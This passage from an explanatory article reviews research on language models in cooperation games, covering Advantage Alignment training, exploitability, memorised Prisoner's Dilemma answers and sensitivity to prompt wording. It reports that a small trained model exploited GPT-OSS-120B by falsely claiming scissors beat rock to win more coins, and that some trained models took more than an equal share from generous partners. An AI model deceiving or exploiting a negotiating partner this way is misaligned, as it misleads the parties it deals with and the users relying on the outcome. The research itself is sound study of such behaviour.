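| Advantage Alignment, trained on the total | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The models trained to maximize the players' total payoff did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less in self-play but lost much less to a greedy opponent. They also took more than an equal share from a generous partner, so their fairness depended partly on whether the other player would retaliate.

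Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play. The method failed in all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, and the model began to produce malformed answers.

The researchers also trained a small model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. The small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. When the researchers trained a new model against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate, because it couldn't earn more by cheating.

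We don't know whether fairness learned in one of these games would carry over to another. The researchers tested the trained models against new opponents, but only in the games the models had trained on. Liu, Du and colleagues found that general training can change how models play, which makes some carry-over plausible. However, a model could also learn to divide coins honestly without learning how to share a fishery.

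### What do the choices mean?

Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that plays tit-for-tat may be repeating a famous answer. Researchers try to prevent this by removing the game's name and replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters. But a model may still recognise the payoffs, especially the standard values of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Affonso used.

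New games are a better test. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour in known games. The researchers then used the models to predict behaviour in games that nobody had yet tested on people. If those predictions prove accurate, it will be hard to argue that the models were only repeating published results. But this would show that the models can imitate people, not how they would act for a user who wants to earn as much as possible.

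A model may also cooperate because it has misunderstood the game. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that Cogito cooperated more than the other two models it tested, and suggests that Cogito may have understood the game less well. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate more than people over 100 rounds. The researchers checked that the models understood the rules, so confusion is a less likely explanation there.

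Wording also affects play, and some changes in wording should. A sensible player may behave differently when told that a round is the last or that the other player makes mistakes, but calling the payoffs coins instead of points shouldn't change its play. When Akata and colleagues varied the labels and units, GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection under nearly every wording, but it cooperated more in two versions that used coins. In Battle of the Sexes, it did not alternate under any wording they tried.

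Other models may be less consistent. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that results in Battle of the Sexes varied substantially with the model and with the prompt language (English, Arabic or Vietnamese). Two users could therefore get different outcomes from copies of the same model if they wrote their prompts in different languages.

The model also has no stake in the payoffs unless the prompt or its training gives it one. The people in Akata and colleagues' experiment earned a cent for each point, but GPT-4 lost nothing by being generous. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of a preference for fairness like the one in Fehr and Schmidt's theory.

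This matters less to someone who lets a model negotiate with their money, because they bear the cost of generous or stubborn play whatever the reason for it. They need to know whether the model would behave the same way in a real negotiation, and Affonso notes that his results haven't been tested in natural-language settings with real stakes.
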